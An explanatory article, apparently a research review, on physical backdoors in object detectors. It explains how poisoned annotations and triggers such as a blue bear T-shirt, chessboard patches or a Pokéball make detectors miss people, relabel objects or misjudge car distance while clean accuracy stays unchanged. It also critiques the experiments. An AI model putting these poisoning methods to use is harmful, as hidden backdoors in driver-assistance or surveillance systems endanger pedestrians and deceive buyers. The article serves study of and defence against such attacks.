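# Physical backdoors in object detectors: hidden, relabelled and phantom objects

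## What is a backdoor in an object detector?

An object detector is a computer-vision model that takes in an image and returns a rectangular box, a class label such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each object it detects. Driver-assistance systems, surveillance cameras and robots use object detectors. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into such a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a printed patch or a particular shirt, is present. Without the trigger, the detector performs about as well as a clean one, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. With the trigger in view, it may miss a pedestrian, label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, or report a person on an empty road.

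A physical trigger is in the scene when the camera takes the picture, while a pasted trigger is added to the image file by editing pixels. Most early research used pasted triggers. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020) points out that this assumes the attacker can access the image-processing software while it runs. An attacker with a physical trigger only has to wear it or hold it up. The paper tested face recognition, not detection. When photographs of a trigger object made up a quarter of the training set, six of seven everyday objects, including sunglasses and a bandana, fooled one standard network at least 98% of the time. The seventh, clip-on earrings, succeeded 69% of the time because the network made little use of the edge of the face.

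### From an image to a list of boxes

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced a detector of the same name that many backdoor studies still test. The detector's first layers turn an image into a coarse grid of features, typically with about 2,400 positions. At each position the network places nine reference boxes, or anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, which gives more than 20,000 candidate boxes per image. A small sub-network shifts the edges of each candidate to fit better and gives it an objectness score, which estimates whether the box holds any object at all. A second stage takes the most promising candidates, about 300 in the original tests, and sorts each into one of the object classes or into "background", the class for boxes with nothing of interest in them.

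Several of those candidates will cover each person. Nothing in the network forces it to produce one box per object, as *Soft-NMS* (2017) explains, so a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) follows. Working on one class at a time, NMS keeps the most confident "person" box, discards every other "person" box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. This leaves two boxes if the two people stand apart, but NMS may discard a correct box if one stands half behind the other.

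Intersection over union (IoU) measures the overlap between two boxes as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a human annotator has drawn a box 100 pixels wide and 200 tall around one of the people. A candidate box of the same size, 10 pixels too far to the right, shares 18,000 square pixels with it, and together they cover 22,000, so the IoU is 0.82. The IoU falls to 0.67 at 20 pixels off and to 0.25 at 60.

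Faster R-CNN also uses IoU during training, to compare its anchors with the annotations, which are the boxes and class labels supplied with each image. An anchor with an IoU above 0.7 counts as an object, and so does the best match for each annotated box, even if its IoU is lower. An anchor whose IoU is below 0.3 with every annotated box counts as background. Training ignores the other anchors, like the candidate 20 pixels off. The procedure draws 256 of the remaining anchors per image, at most half of them objects, and adjusts the network to score them correctly.

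The annotations therefore determine what counts as an object. If the two people stand well apart and nobody drew a box around the one on the left, every anchor on that person has an IoU near zero with the only "person" box in the image, so the procedure treats those anchors as background. Training then penalises the network for detecting that person, just as it would for detecting one on bare pavement. One such omission does little harm, but if the people without boxes all share a visible feature, the network can learn that the feature means background.

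The standard score for a detector is mean average precision (mAP). Lowering the confidence cut-off step by step gives a series of precision and recall values for each class. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of annotated objects that the detector finds. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over all classes. A box is correct only if it has the right class and its IoU with the annotation passes a threshold, often 0.5. A buyer would check clean mAP, the score on images without a trigger, and a competent attacker leaves it almost unchanged.

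### Three families of detector

Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector, which proposes regions and then classifies them. One-stage detectors, the best known of which are the YOLO series, skip the proposals and predict boxes and classes over a grid. YOLOv3 produces 120,960 boxes for an image of 1,024 by 1,920 pixels, according to *Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection* (2019). During training, the detector learns to predict "no object" for every box that has no annotated object to match.

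Transformer detectors use attention, which lets every part of the image influence every prediction. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first prominent one, DETR. It outputs a fixed number of predictions, many more than an image has objects. Training matches each annotated object to exactly one prediction and teaches the model to output "no object" for the rest. This penalizes duplicates, so DETR needs no NMS. DINO is a later detector in the same family.

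All three families have some equivalent of the background class and learn from annotations that somebody supplied. They pick their background examples differently, which affects how easily an attacker can plant a backdoor.

### The stop sign and the Post-it note

The founding experiment in this field used an object detector. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained Faster R-CNN on 8,612 images of US traffic signs. They added copies of some images with a small picture on the sign, about the size of a Post-it note, and changed the label of those signs from "stop" to "speed limit". They tried a yellow square, a bomb and a flower as triggers. The backdoored networks classified between 90% and 94% of the triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was 87% to 90%, against 90% for a network without a backdoor.

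Then they stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph proves that a pasted trigger can carry over to paper, and it says nothing about how often. (They took the note down afterwards and made sure that no cars were near.)

*BadNets* also established the vocabulary. The trigger is a secret property of an input, chosen by the attacker, that causes the wrong output. The backdoor is the link between the trigger and that output, stored in the network's weights. An attacker usually creates this link by tampering with some of the training images, and the poisoning rate is the share of images altered. In a test on handwritten digits, Gu and his co-authors found that a higher rate made the trigger more reliable but also raised the error on clean images.

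The poisoning rate also matters to defenders because it determines how likely a spot check is to include a poisoned image. Ma, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Dangerous Cloak*, needed only 502 poisoned images, about 3% of their training set, to make YOLO detectors ignore anyone in a certain T-shirt. An auditor who opened 100 images at random from that set would see about three poisoned ones, and would still have to notice that a box was missing.

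### Why a detector can fail in more ways than a classifier

An image classifier returns one label per image, so a backdoor can only change that label. A detector returns a list of detected objects, so an attacker can add, remove or alter an entry, or corrupt the whole list. The first four goals below were defined in *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022), the first work devoted to backdoors in detectors, and later researchers added the last.

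- Disappearance: the trigger makes the detector miss an object.
- Generation: the trigger makes the detector report a phantom object.
- Regional misclassification: the trigger changes the label of the object that carries it.
- Global misclassification: a single trigger changes the label of every object in the image.
- Untargeted failure: the trigger spoils the detector's output in general, with no particular wrong answer in view.

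These attacks overlap, despite their different names. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, observe that most detectors treat a box with no convincing class as background, so making an object disappear amounts to relabelling it as "background". They also use "untargeted" in a narrower sense, for a disappearance backdoor that can hide an object of any class.

The wider range of attacks also makes defence harder. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* that defences designed for whole-image classifiers do not automatically work on detectors. Chan and colleagues had already run into this problem, because many existing methods assumed a simple network that gives one answer per image, whereas a detector has several interacting parts and outputs many boxes.

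Later papers often use *BadDet* for comparison. Chan and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, one from each of the two detector families then in common use. They trained on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 classes of everyday objects, and on the larger COCO, which has 80. The trigger was a half-transparent chessboard patch blended into the image. It was 9 pixels across for phantom objects, 29 for disappearance and regional misclassification, and 49 for global misclassification. The target class was "person" throughout the main experiments, and the poisoning rate was 10% for phantom objects, 20% for disappearance and 30% for both kinds of relabelling. Apart from the poisoned data, training was normal.

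Chan and colleagues put the trigger into every test image. A phantom or relabelled object counted as a success if its box had a confidence and an IoU both above 0.5. A person counted as vanished if the confidence dropped from above 0.5 to below it. That rule could overstate the attack's success, since even a drop to 0.45 would count, but it mattered little here because the vanished boxes had an average confidence below 0.22. To check that the patch was not simply covering people up, they also ran triggered images through clean detectors, and fewer than 5% of the people vanished.

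These figures need two qualifications. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered cases in which the intended error occurs, has a different denominator for different attack goals. The main experiments also used only pasted triggers, such as a chessboard pattern blended into an image file. Chan and colleagues state that their attacks can carry over to the physical world, but these experiments did not test triggers that were printed, placed in a real scene and photographed.

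### How a backdoor differs from an adversarial patch

A person can also use an adversarial patch to evade a detector that nobody has tampered with. The patch is a printed pattern, held up or worn, that an attacker has optimised against a particular model to exploit errors it already makes. The optimisation leaves the attacker little control over how the pattern looks, and it often looks strange. Movement, distance, viewing angle and folds in cloth all weaken its effect.

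With a backdoor, the attacker picks the trigger first, and training then teaches the model to respond to it. The trigger can therefore be something that draws no attention, such as the shop-bought T-shirt, costing about $3.50, that Ma and colleagues used. Gu and colleagues regard adversarial inputs as bugs in honestly trained models. They expect backdoors to remain a threat even if someone fixes those bugs, because neural networks are designed to pick out particular properties of an input.

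Ma and colleagues compared their shirt with three earlier attempts to hide people with adversarial patterns: a patch on cardboard, a patch on a T-shirt, and a pattern its designers called an invisibility cloak. The percentages are success rates.

| Method | Detector | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patch on cardboard | YOLOv2 | 19% | 17% |
| Adversarial patch on a T-shirt | YOLOv2 | 64% | 47% |
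| "Invisibility cloak" pattern | YOLOv2 | not given | 50% |
| Backdoor with shirt trigger | YOLOv3 | 90.5% | 99.29% |
| Backdoor with shirt trigger | YOLOv4 | 94.74% | 99.39% |

The gap is large but imprecise. Ma and colleagues say that the test sets differ, because the earlier ones were not public, and they offer the table as a general, qualitative comparison. The detectors differ as well. More importantly, planting a backdoor requires access to the victim's training data or training process, while printing a patch does not, and that access partly explains the high success rates.

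### Three ways in

In data poisoning, the attacker supplies only images or annotations. In Chan and colleagues' scenario, the attacker alters a small portion of the images and annotations in a clean dataset and publishes the result online. The victim downloads it, chooses an architecture, and trains and tests the detector without interference. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes the same route for backdoors in general, through the code- and model-sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face. Ma and colleagues think object detection is especially exposed to poisoning because drawing and checking boxes is tedious. Buyers of annotated data expect some mistakes, so they may take a few poisoned images for ordinary annotation errors.

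Outsourced training gives the attacker much more control. The user sends a dataset and a description of the network to a contractor, who sends back the trained weights. A dishonest contractor can add images, change the training settings, or write some of the weights by hand. Gu and colleagues assume that the contractor must keep to the architecture the user specified, and that the finished model must reach the user's target accuracy on validation images the contractor has never seen. The accuracy requirement is a weak check against a backdoor, because those images contain no trigger. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) describes a newer version of this arrangement, in which the user wants a ready-made detector adapted to their own data and the contractor plants the backdoor during the adaptation.

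An attacker who supplies a pretrained model has complete control over it until the user downloads it. In *DETOUR* (2026), the malicious provider chooses the architecture, weights and training, releases the detector as open source, and can do nothing more after that. Many users fine-tune such a model, training it further on their own clean data, and the backdoor has to survive this. Gu and colleagues tested this by retraining their backdoored US sign network to recognise Swedish signs. The backdoor survived in weakened form. The new network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones, while a network without the backdoor lost only about 2.5 points to the same trigger. When they amplified the neurons that responded to the trigger before handing the model over, accuracy on triggered images fell to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean images also fell, to 68.3%.

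Researchers disagree about which attacker to assume. Chan and colleagues, like Wenger and colleagues, assume an attacker who can only poison the training data. Dunnett and colleagues assume training control, meaning the attacker can also alter the training procedure. They argue that companies routinely rent training from cloud services or build on other people's weights, and that poisoned data alone plants unreliable backdoors in detectors. Both claims may well be right. But someone who trains a detector in-house on downloaded images has no reason to worry about a result that depends on training control, and weak results for data poisoning don't show that a downloaded model is safe.

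Gu and colleagues also looked into how carefully people check the models they download. In 2017 the Caffe Model Zoo, the most popular repository of pretrained models, hosted 39 of them. Listings can include a checksum, a short code that reveals whether a file has changed, but 22 had none. Another listing's checksum did not match the file, and none of the 24 comments under the model mentioned it. Gu and colleagues suspected that the model's author had updated it and forgotten to update the checksum. The backdoors in this literature are tests rather than real incidents, planted by Gu, Chan, Ma, Dunnett and their colleagues in their own models.

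## How can a shirt hide its wearer from a detector?

The T-shirt in *Dangerous Cloak* hides its wearer because the detector is trained partly on images in which the wearer has no box. Ma and colleagues filmed three volunteers indoors and outdoors, cut the videos into still frames, and drew a box around every person except whoever was wearing a blue shirt with a cartoon bear on the front. They added these frames to an ordinary training set without pasting anything into the pictures, and no label mentions the shirt.

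### How a missing box becomes a blind spot

Suppose a training frame shows two people, one in the blue shirt and one in a black shirt with the same bear, and only the person in black has a labelled box. A candidate detection that fits the person in black then has a target score of 1, and one that fits the person in blue has a target of 0. A common penalty for a score p is −log(p) when the target is 1 and −log(1 − p) when it is 0. If the detector already recognises people well and gives both candidates 0.95, the penalty is about 0.05 for the person in black and 3.0 for the person in blue. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty, so this frame mainly trains it to lower the score of the person in blue.

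The detector incurs the smallest training penalty by continuing to detect people in general and lowering the score wherever the shirt is visible. If it lowered everybody's score, it would incur a large penalty for each of the many people in the rest of the training set who do have boxes. The shirt therefore becomes evidence against an object, strong enough to outweigh the head, arms and legs around it. Chan and colleagues, who built the same kind of backdoor with a pasted patch, describe the trigger as offsetting the person's features.

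Ma and colleagues also included black and yellow versions of the bear shirt and drew boxes around the people wearing them. Without these examples, the detector could have learned to treat anyone with a bear print as background. Including them meant that only the combination of blue cloth and bear distinguished the unboxed people. Anyone who opened one of the frames with an unboxed person could still see that the box was missing, and later attacks tried to remove that visible clue.

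### Why hiding a person is harder than relabelling one

Dozens of candidate boxes may overlap the same body, and a disappearance backdoor has to push all of them below the confidence cut-off. If it suppresses the ten best candidates but the eleventh still clears the cut-off with a score of 0.6, the detector reports the eleventh and the person is not hidden. Relabelling is easier, at least as researchers usually count it, because one confident box with the wrong class is enough for a success.

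As a rough calculation, suppose 20 candidate boxes overlap a person and the trigger has a 1% chance of failing to suppress each one, independently of the others. At least one box would then remain for about 18% of people (1 − 0.99²⁰), leaving them visible even though the trigger works on 99% of boxes. In practice, neighbouring boxes cover much the same pixels, so the failures are not independent, which helps the attacker.

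Ma and colleagues point out that designers of adversarial patches had already run into this problem. Leaving the wearer's box out of the training labels avoids it in one-stage detectors, because all the boxes over the wearer receive the same correction at once. Faster R-CNN trains on only a small random sample of candidate boxes, and the same frames hid the wearer just 14% of the time on average when the training procedure was unchanged.

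### Filming the shirt

Ma and colleagues started with 14,041 clean photographs from PASCAL VOC. They added 502 frames of their own, and later 50 more taken in poor light and at longer range, so that their frames made up just under 4% of the training set. They used this set to train three one-stage detectors, YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and the anchor-free CenterNet. To save time, they started from partly trained networks. The two YOLO models had already been trained to detect objects on COCO, while CenterNet had only a pretrained image-recognition network to build on.

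The test used 17 clips of 6 to 22 seconds, filmed in six settings with an iPhone 11 at 60 frames per second, each in one take without editing. Two shorter clips came from a crowded indoor scene with chairs and dining tables, where the bystanders did not know about the experiment. The footage came to about 11,800 frames. The ASR is the share of tested frames in which the detector failed to put a box around the wearer with an IoU of at least 0.5.

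| Setting | Clips | Distance | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors, seated or turning | 3 | 1–2 m | 90.50% | 94.74% | 100% |
| Corridor, partly backlit | 1 | up to 5 m | 98.11% | 100% | 91.37% |
| Camera circling the wearer | 1 | up to 1 m | 100% | 99.76% | 100% |
| Open ground outdoors | 5 | up to 7 m | 99.29% | 99.39% | 98.37% |
| Car-park entrance | 3 | up to 8 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
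| Basketball court, over 10 people | 3 | 1–10 m | 100% | 99.11% | 100% |
| Indoor crowd | 2 | under 4 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The worst single result was 82.87%, for YOLOv3 on a clip of someone turning in a full circle indoors. Crowds made little difference. With six people walking outdoors, all three detectors missed the wearer in every frame but still detected the other people, the chairs and the bicycles.

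After Ma and colleagues added the extra 50 frames, the average share of frames in which YOLOv3 missed the wearer rose from 85.88% to 97.88%. It rose from 58.17% to 100% in one basketball-court clip and from 70.37% to 100% in one car-park clip. A small number of images matched to the place of use can therefore repair a weak backdoor. But the improvement was measured on the same clips that exposed the weakness, so the final figures describe an attacker who knows roughly where and in what light the shirt will appear. The earlier figures are probably a better guide to an attacker who does not.

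Measuring the finished model's accuracy on clean images would not have revealed the backdoor. The backdoored YOLOv3 had a clean mAP of 86.14%, against 86.19% for a clean model, and the backdoored CenterNet had 76.53% against 76.50%. The backdoored YOLOv4 scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart, at 86.29% against 85.15%, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the additional training on clean images. Average precision for the "person" class changed by less than one point in all three detectors. Some other classes changed more, such as potted plants in CenterNet, which fell from 54.66% to 49.95%, but that would not point to a backdoor that affects people.

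### Is it really the shirt?

A detector could miss the wearer for reasons unrelated to the trigger. It might have learned the volunteers' faces or be bad at detecting people in cartoon T-shirts. Several controls address these possibilities.

Nobody who wore the blue shirt in the test videos had appeared in the training frames. In a separate test with CenterNet, five students stood in a row in the same shirt in five colours and took turns wearing the blue one. Each time, the detector missed the student in blue and found the other four. Two of the other colours, red and grey, were absent from the training frames, so the detector had not simply memorised the black and yellow shirts as exceptions. The detector also missed a student who wore the blue shirt back to front, as long as the blue cloth and the bear were both in view.

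In the most informative control, three people walk down the car-park ramp with their backs to the camera. One wears the blue shirt, but the bear is on the front, out of the camera's view. The detector found all three people, so neither blue cloth alone nor the wearer's presence in a familiar place activates the backdoor.

Ma and colleagues marked that clip's ASR as "not applicable" and left it out of the headline averages because, they argue, no attack is taking place when the trigger is hidden. That is fair for measuring how well the trigger works, but an estimate of how long a person in the shirt would stay hidden from a real camera would need to include the clip. Counting it as roughly zero would cut CenterNet's average over the 17 clips from 98.95% to about 93%.

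In one clip the wearer makes a full turn, and in another the camera moves from behind the wearer to the front. Ma and colleagues state that the detector finds the wearer in both clips while the bear is out of sight, yet CenterNet's ASR is 100% in both. Both can be true only if frames without a visible bear did not count, just as the car-park clip did not. If so, every percentage in the table measures only how often the detector misses the wearer while the print faces the camera.

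### What the clips cannot settle

The 11,800 frames come from 19 takes. At 60 frames per second, a walking person moves about two centimetres between frames, so consecutive frames are nearly identical. If the detector misses someone in one frame, it will very likely miss them in the next. A result of "100% of 660 frames" is therefore closer to one successful trial than to 660, and a margin of error based on the frame count would mean little.

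The clips also don't isolate the effect of any one factor, because each clip changed several at once. The indoor ones, for instance, combined dimmer light with more turning. Ma and colleagues name distance and lighting as the most important factors in one place, and angle and lighting in another. Either ranking is a reasonable guess from watching the failures, not a measurement. It makes sense that the print's visibility would matter, because the YOLO models shrink each picture to 416 pixels on a side. A bear 40 pixels wide in the original 1,920-pixel frame is about nine pixels wide when the detector processes it.

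The greatest distance tested was 10 metres. That is enough for an entrance camera or a shop, but a car at 50 km/h travels 10 metres in about 0.7 seconds, and a driver-assistance system has to detect a pedestrian much earlier. Ma and colleagues motivate their work with a self-driving car that ignores everyone in a certain company uniform, but they did not test this in their videos. They used one shirt design throughout, apart from a preliminary trial with a hat. They preferred the shirt because a guard may ask someone to take off a hat but seldom a T-shirt.

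### What the 2025 version adds

Three years later, Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues published the experiment again in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025), with the same success rates for the three one-stage detectors. They also released the 552 training frames and the 19 videos so that other researchers can test detectors and defences on them.

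The 2025 paper distinguishes more carefully between attackers than the 2022 paper, which mostly assumed a dishonest contractor who trains the model. It attributes the same results for YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet to data poisoning, which gives the attacker less control, because the attack on these detectors needed only the added frames. This reading is legitimate, and it makes the results more worrying because many more people can contribute images than can run somebody else's training. However, the researchers chose the starting networks and training schedule themselves, and a real victim might choose differently.

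The controls also now include a figure for the back-view clip, in which the detector missed the wearer in 5 of 661 frames, or about 0.75%. Ma and colleagues bought three more blue T-shirts with different prints and filmed someone in each. The detector missed the wearer in 0.42%, 14.5% and 0% of frames for the three shirts.

The 14.5% means that a stranger wearing that second shirt would sometimes go undetected without knowing that a backdoor exists. Ma and colleagues trace this to the training frames, which contained bears on shirts of other colours, labelled with boxes, but no blue shirts with other prints. These frames pushed the detector to learn the colour, but much less to learn the exact picture. The researchers expect that adding blue shirts with other prints would fix the problem, though they did not try it. The spillover to similar clothes helps defenders, because it produces unexplained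 misses that testers could notice, but it is also a safety hazard in its own right.

### A small patch hides people less reliably

The disappearance backdoor in *BadDet* also relies on missing boxes, but its trigger is pasted into the images. In the poisoned images, Chan and colleagues put their 29-pixel chessboard on the top-left corner of every person's box, deleted those boxes from the annotations and kept the boxes of all other objects. The table gives average precision for the "person" class on test images without and with the trigger.

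| Detector | Data | ASR | "Person" precision, clean | "Person" precision, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | PASCAL VOC | 67.3% | 76.6% | 27.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | COCO | 80.0% | 56.8% | 11.2% |
| YOLOv3 | PASCAL VOC | 55.3% | 76.8% | 51.0% |
| YOLOv3 | COCO | 57.4% | 75.3% | 32.1% |

These rates are well below those of the shirt, and also below the 95% or more that Chan and colleagues achieved with phantom objects. Chan and colleagues explain that hiding a person works less often because the network has to learn that the patch cancels everything else that looks like a person, whereas for a phantom it only needs to recognise the patch.

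The fairest comparison between the two studies is YOLOv3 on PASCAL VOC, since both used 416-pixel input and took their clean images from the dataset's 2007 and 2012 editions. Chan and colleagues hid 55.3% of people, while Ma and colleagues hid their wearer in 97.88% of frames. The amount of poisoned data cannot explain this gap, because Chan and colleagues poisoned 20% of the images, about five times the share in the shirt experiment.

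The size of the trigger is a more likely explanation. In a person's bounding box 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, the chessboard covers about 4% of the area, in a corner that may not touch the body, whereas a T-shirt covers most of the torso. When Chan and colleagues varied only the patch size, larger patches hid people better. Position seems to matter less. When they put the patch at a random place inside the box, the ASR for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC was 67.8%, almost the same as before.

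The tests also counted different people. Chan and colleagues counted every annotated person in ordinary photographs, including small and half-hidden ones, while Ma and colleagues counted one cooperative volunteer standing within 10 metres of a phone. The 50 extra frames matched to difficult conditions gave the shirt a further advantage. In *BadDet*, every person in a test image carried a patch, and having many triggers at once may have helped the attacker. Dunnett and colleagues avoid this by making a separate test image for each object, with the trigger on that object only. No experiment has varied all these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes to the gap is a matter of judgement.

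Common objects may also be easier to hide than rare ones. When Chan and colleagues switched the target from people, the most frequent class, to sheep, the ASR for disappearance fell to 37.2%, while the phantom backdoor worked as well as before. They conclude that a disappearance backdoor needs many examples of its target. But they poisoned only 1% of the images in the sheep test, compared with 20% in the test on people, so the lower poisoning rate could also explain the drop.

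### Hiding vehicles

The missing-box mechanism is not specific to people. Ma and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a particular number plate could be the trigger, so that other self-driving cars would fail to detect the car carrying it. They did not test this, and their own results give some reason to doubt it, since a plate is much smaller relative to a car than a shirt is to a person, and traffic cameras see it from further away.

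In *AutoDetect* (September 2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO describe an adversary who tampers with a training set and later fixes a printed patch to a tank or a building, so that the detector mislabels or overlooks it. They tested only mislabelling. They adapted the global misclassification backdoor from *BadDet* so that one patch in an image is meant to make the detector label every object a "military truck". A tank with that label still appears on the operator's screen, so the results are little evidence of whether a patch could hide one.

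Their dataset, assembled from public sources, had 1,456 images and three classes: civilian car, military truck and military tank. They trained YOLOv3 and YOLOv10 on it with pasted patches of 10 to 50 pixels. When they poisoned 20% of the images, which they tried only on YOLOv10, the ASR never exceeded 10%. At 40% it reached 52.2% on YOLOv3, but the F1 score on clean images, which combines precision and recall, fell from 94.2% to 71.5%, enough for a competent buyer to notice.

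On clean images, the detectors often called unpatched vehicles trucks as well, in many cases at least as often as patched ones. Liezenga and colleagues suspect that the large number of wrong labels, not the patch, caused most of the errors. If so, bad training explains these results better than a backdoor does. The researchers still consider the risk worth guarding against, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether a patch fixed to a real vehicle would work like one pasted into an image.

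Other work does aim to hide objects from a vehicle's sensors. *BadFusion* (2024) uses triggers in the camera image to attack 3D detectors that combine several sensors. The poisoned annotations keep the box but move its centre farther away or closer, which leaves the object's true position without a correct annotation. The attack succeeded in both hiding objects and resizing their boxes. Larger triggers and higher poisoning rates did not help, contrary to what Chan and colleagues found for flat images. According to the paper, a possible reason is that a larger trigger varies more in appearance between poisoned examples.

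In their 2025 paper, Ma and colleagues also cite a 2022 disappearance attack on LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, and a 2024 one on thermal cameras, which needed a poisoning rate of about 20%. They mention physical tests with traffic signs and vehicles that Doan and colleagues published in 2024 with a public dataset.

A backdoor can be dangerous even when the detector still finds the car. *ShrinkBox* (2025) targets driver-assistance systems that use the height of a car's bounding box to estimate its distance. Its poisoned annotations keep every car but shrink its box to the size it would have if the car were five metres further away. The trigger is a picture of a Pokéball, scaled to 40% of the box's height and pasted in the middle of the car. When the trigger is in view, the system overestimates the distance to the car.

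Standard scoring can miss such an error. Box height is roughly inversely proportional to distance, so if a car 20 metres away has a true box 50 pixels tall, a box that places it five metres too far away would be 40 pixels tall. If the width shrinks in proportion and the centre stays put, the IoU with the true box is 0.64, and the detection counts as correct under the usual threshold of 0.5. For a car 10 metres away, the same five-metre shift lowers the IoU to 0.44, and the detection counts as an error.

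## How does a trigger relabel one object or every object?

To make a detector mislabel objects, an attacker changes the class names in the training annotations and leaves the boxes where they are. Suppose a training image shows a car, a bus and a pedestrian, and the attacker wants the detector to label all of them "person". For regional misclassification, Chan and colleagues paste one trigger onto the top-left corner of the car's box and another onto the bus's box, and rename both objects "person". For global misclassification, they paste a single trigger into the top-left corner of the whole image and rename the same two objects. The pedestrian is already labelled "person", so that label stays. The two poisoned images have identical annotations and differ only in the number and position of their triggers.

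Because the boxes remain correct, the detector still learns where objects are. The only new thing it learns is to give the trigger more weight than the look of a car or a bus when it picks a class. Chan and colleagues imagine a security system that mistakes a malicious car for an authorised person, and a patch on a highway that makes the detector label every object a person, so that a self-driving car brakes at once.

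The false label can be a particular class, as when the Post-it note in *BadNets* turned stop signs into speed-limit signs, or any wrong one. In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), the note makes a sign detector choose either of the two wrong categories, and it cut the detector's accuracy from 85% on clean signs to under 1%. The trigger need not be a patch. *FIGhost* (2025) uses fluorescent ink on traffic signs, and in *CIS-BA* (2025), Zhao, Lang and colleagues made detectors label a person a "stop sign" when the person held an umbrella overhead.

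### Why one distant trigger is harder to learn

A regional trigger lies inside the box whose label has to change, whereas a global trigger may be at the other end of the image. The second stage of Faster R-CNN classifies features cropped from each candidate box, and the convolutional layers that produce those features draw mostly on nearby pixels. A patch in the top-left corner can therefore affect a bus on the far right only if the earlier layers carry information about the patch that far. The bus itself looks the same as a clean bus, so the pixels inside its box all support the true label.

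The table gives the success rates Chan and colleagues reached at their 30% poisoning rate, and the average precision for "person" when they scored the triggered images against the false annotations.

| Detector | Data | Regional ASR | Global ASR | "Person" precision, regional | "Person" precision, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | PASCAL VOC | 88.2% | 61.5% | 80.3% | 59.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | COCO | 62.8% | 47.4% | 56.7% | 37.5% |
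| YOLOv3 | PASCAL VOC | 75.7% | 75.7% | 70.5% | 53.0% |
| YOLOv3 | COCO | 59.4% | 48.5% | 59.6% | 51.8% |

The global form did worse in three of the four pairs. Chan and colleagues state that it always does worse on the same detector and data, but both figures for YOLOv3 on PASCAL VOC are 75.7%. The second may be a copying error, because the precision for that pair drops by more than 17 points, as one would expect if the global form were weaker there too.

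Both forms worked less well on COCO. Chan and colleagues attribute this to COCO's many small objects, which the backdoored model cannot detect. They calculate ASR by dividing the number of relabelled boxes by the number of annotated objects that were not originally people, so an object the detector misses counts as a failed attack. The regional Faster R-CNN had a clean mAP of 36.1% on COCO, against 67.2% on PASCAL VOC, so much of the shortfall probably comes from objects it would have missed anyway.

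Every object in the test images except the people carried a patch, so a high regional score is also no evidence that an unpatched car beside a patched one would keep its label.

The choice of false label made little difference. When Chan and colleagues switched from "person" to the much rarer "sheep", Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC reached 85.2% for the regional form and 69.4% for the global form. Placing the trigger at random, inside the box or anywhere in the image, gave 88.3% and 58.9%, also close to the original results. However, they randomised the position in both the training and test images.

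*DETOUR* also tests a trigger trained at only one position, using DETR, whose image-wide attention should suit a global trigger. With a 50-pixel trigger at the training position, the ASR on COCO was 85.2%. Averaged over positions stepped across the image, it fell to 4.5%. The network had learned the trigger's position as well as its appearance. In preliminary tests on a smaller DETR, alternating between two training positions raised the average from 5.9% to between 17% and 47%, depending on the pair, but the gains stayed near those positions. A patch on a real road shifts across the frame as the car moves, so an attacker would have to vary the trigger's position throughout training.

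Fine-tuning on clean images also weakens relabelling attacks. Chan and colleagues fine-tuned detectors trained on poisoned COCO images on clean PASCAL VOC images. The regional ASR fell from 62.8% to 18.1% for Faster R-CNN and from 59.4% to 17.6% for YOLOv3, and the global ASR ended at about 14% for both. They attribute this to differences in how the two datasets define some classes. For example, "TV" covers monitors and games in PASCAL VOC but only televisions in COCO. After fine-tuning, the trigger made the detectors label only 5% of TVs as people, compared with 38% of cars.

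### What the detector may learn instead

A poisoned image for the regional form contains a trigger and a "person" box in the same place. This fits both the intended rule, to rename the object under the trigger, and a simpler one, to report a person wherever the trigger appears. In *Mask-Based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection*, Shin (2024) used a faint pattern confined to the object's box as the trigger. To counter the simpler rule, Shin spread the pattern over the entire image with a probability of 20% and relabelled every object. In those images, the pattern is everywhere but the boxes surround only real objects, so the trigger alone no longer predicts a box.

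Overlapping objects caused a further problem. If a triggered car partly covers a clean one, some of the pattern falls inside the clean car's box, so training teaches the network both to respond to the trigger and to ignore it. Shin therefore poisoned the clean car too, along with anything that overlapped it, and so on down the chain. This keeps the training labels consistent, but the attack can no longer target a single object in an overlapping group.

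On PASCAL VOC, Shin's detectors relabelled 95.0% of triggered objects with Faster R-CNN, 96.5% with YOLOv3 and 96.2% with YOLOv5. These rates are much higher than those of Chan and colleagues, but Shin controlled training and optimised the pattern together with the detector. Shin also judged success against what the detector found in the same image without the trigger, so objects it would have missed anyway did not count as failures. The pattern changed each pixel by at most 1% or 2% of its range, and the tests were entirely digital.

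### Two labels on one object

A detector that learns to report a person but not to stop reporting the car will report both. Dunnett and colleagues found that this happens often, and call the results duplicate detections. NMS does not remove them because it works within one class, so a "person" box does not suppress a "car" box in the same place. In detectors that score each class independently, even a single box can have high scores for both.

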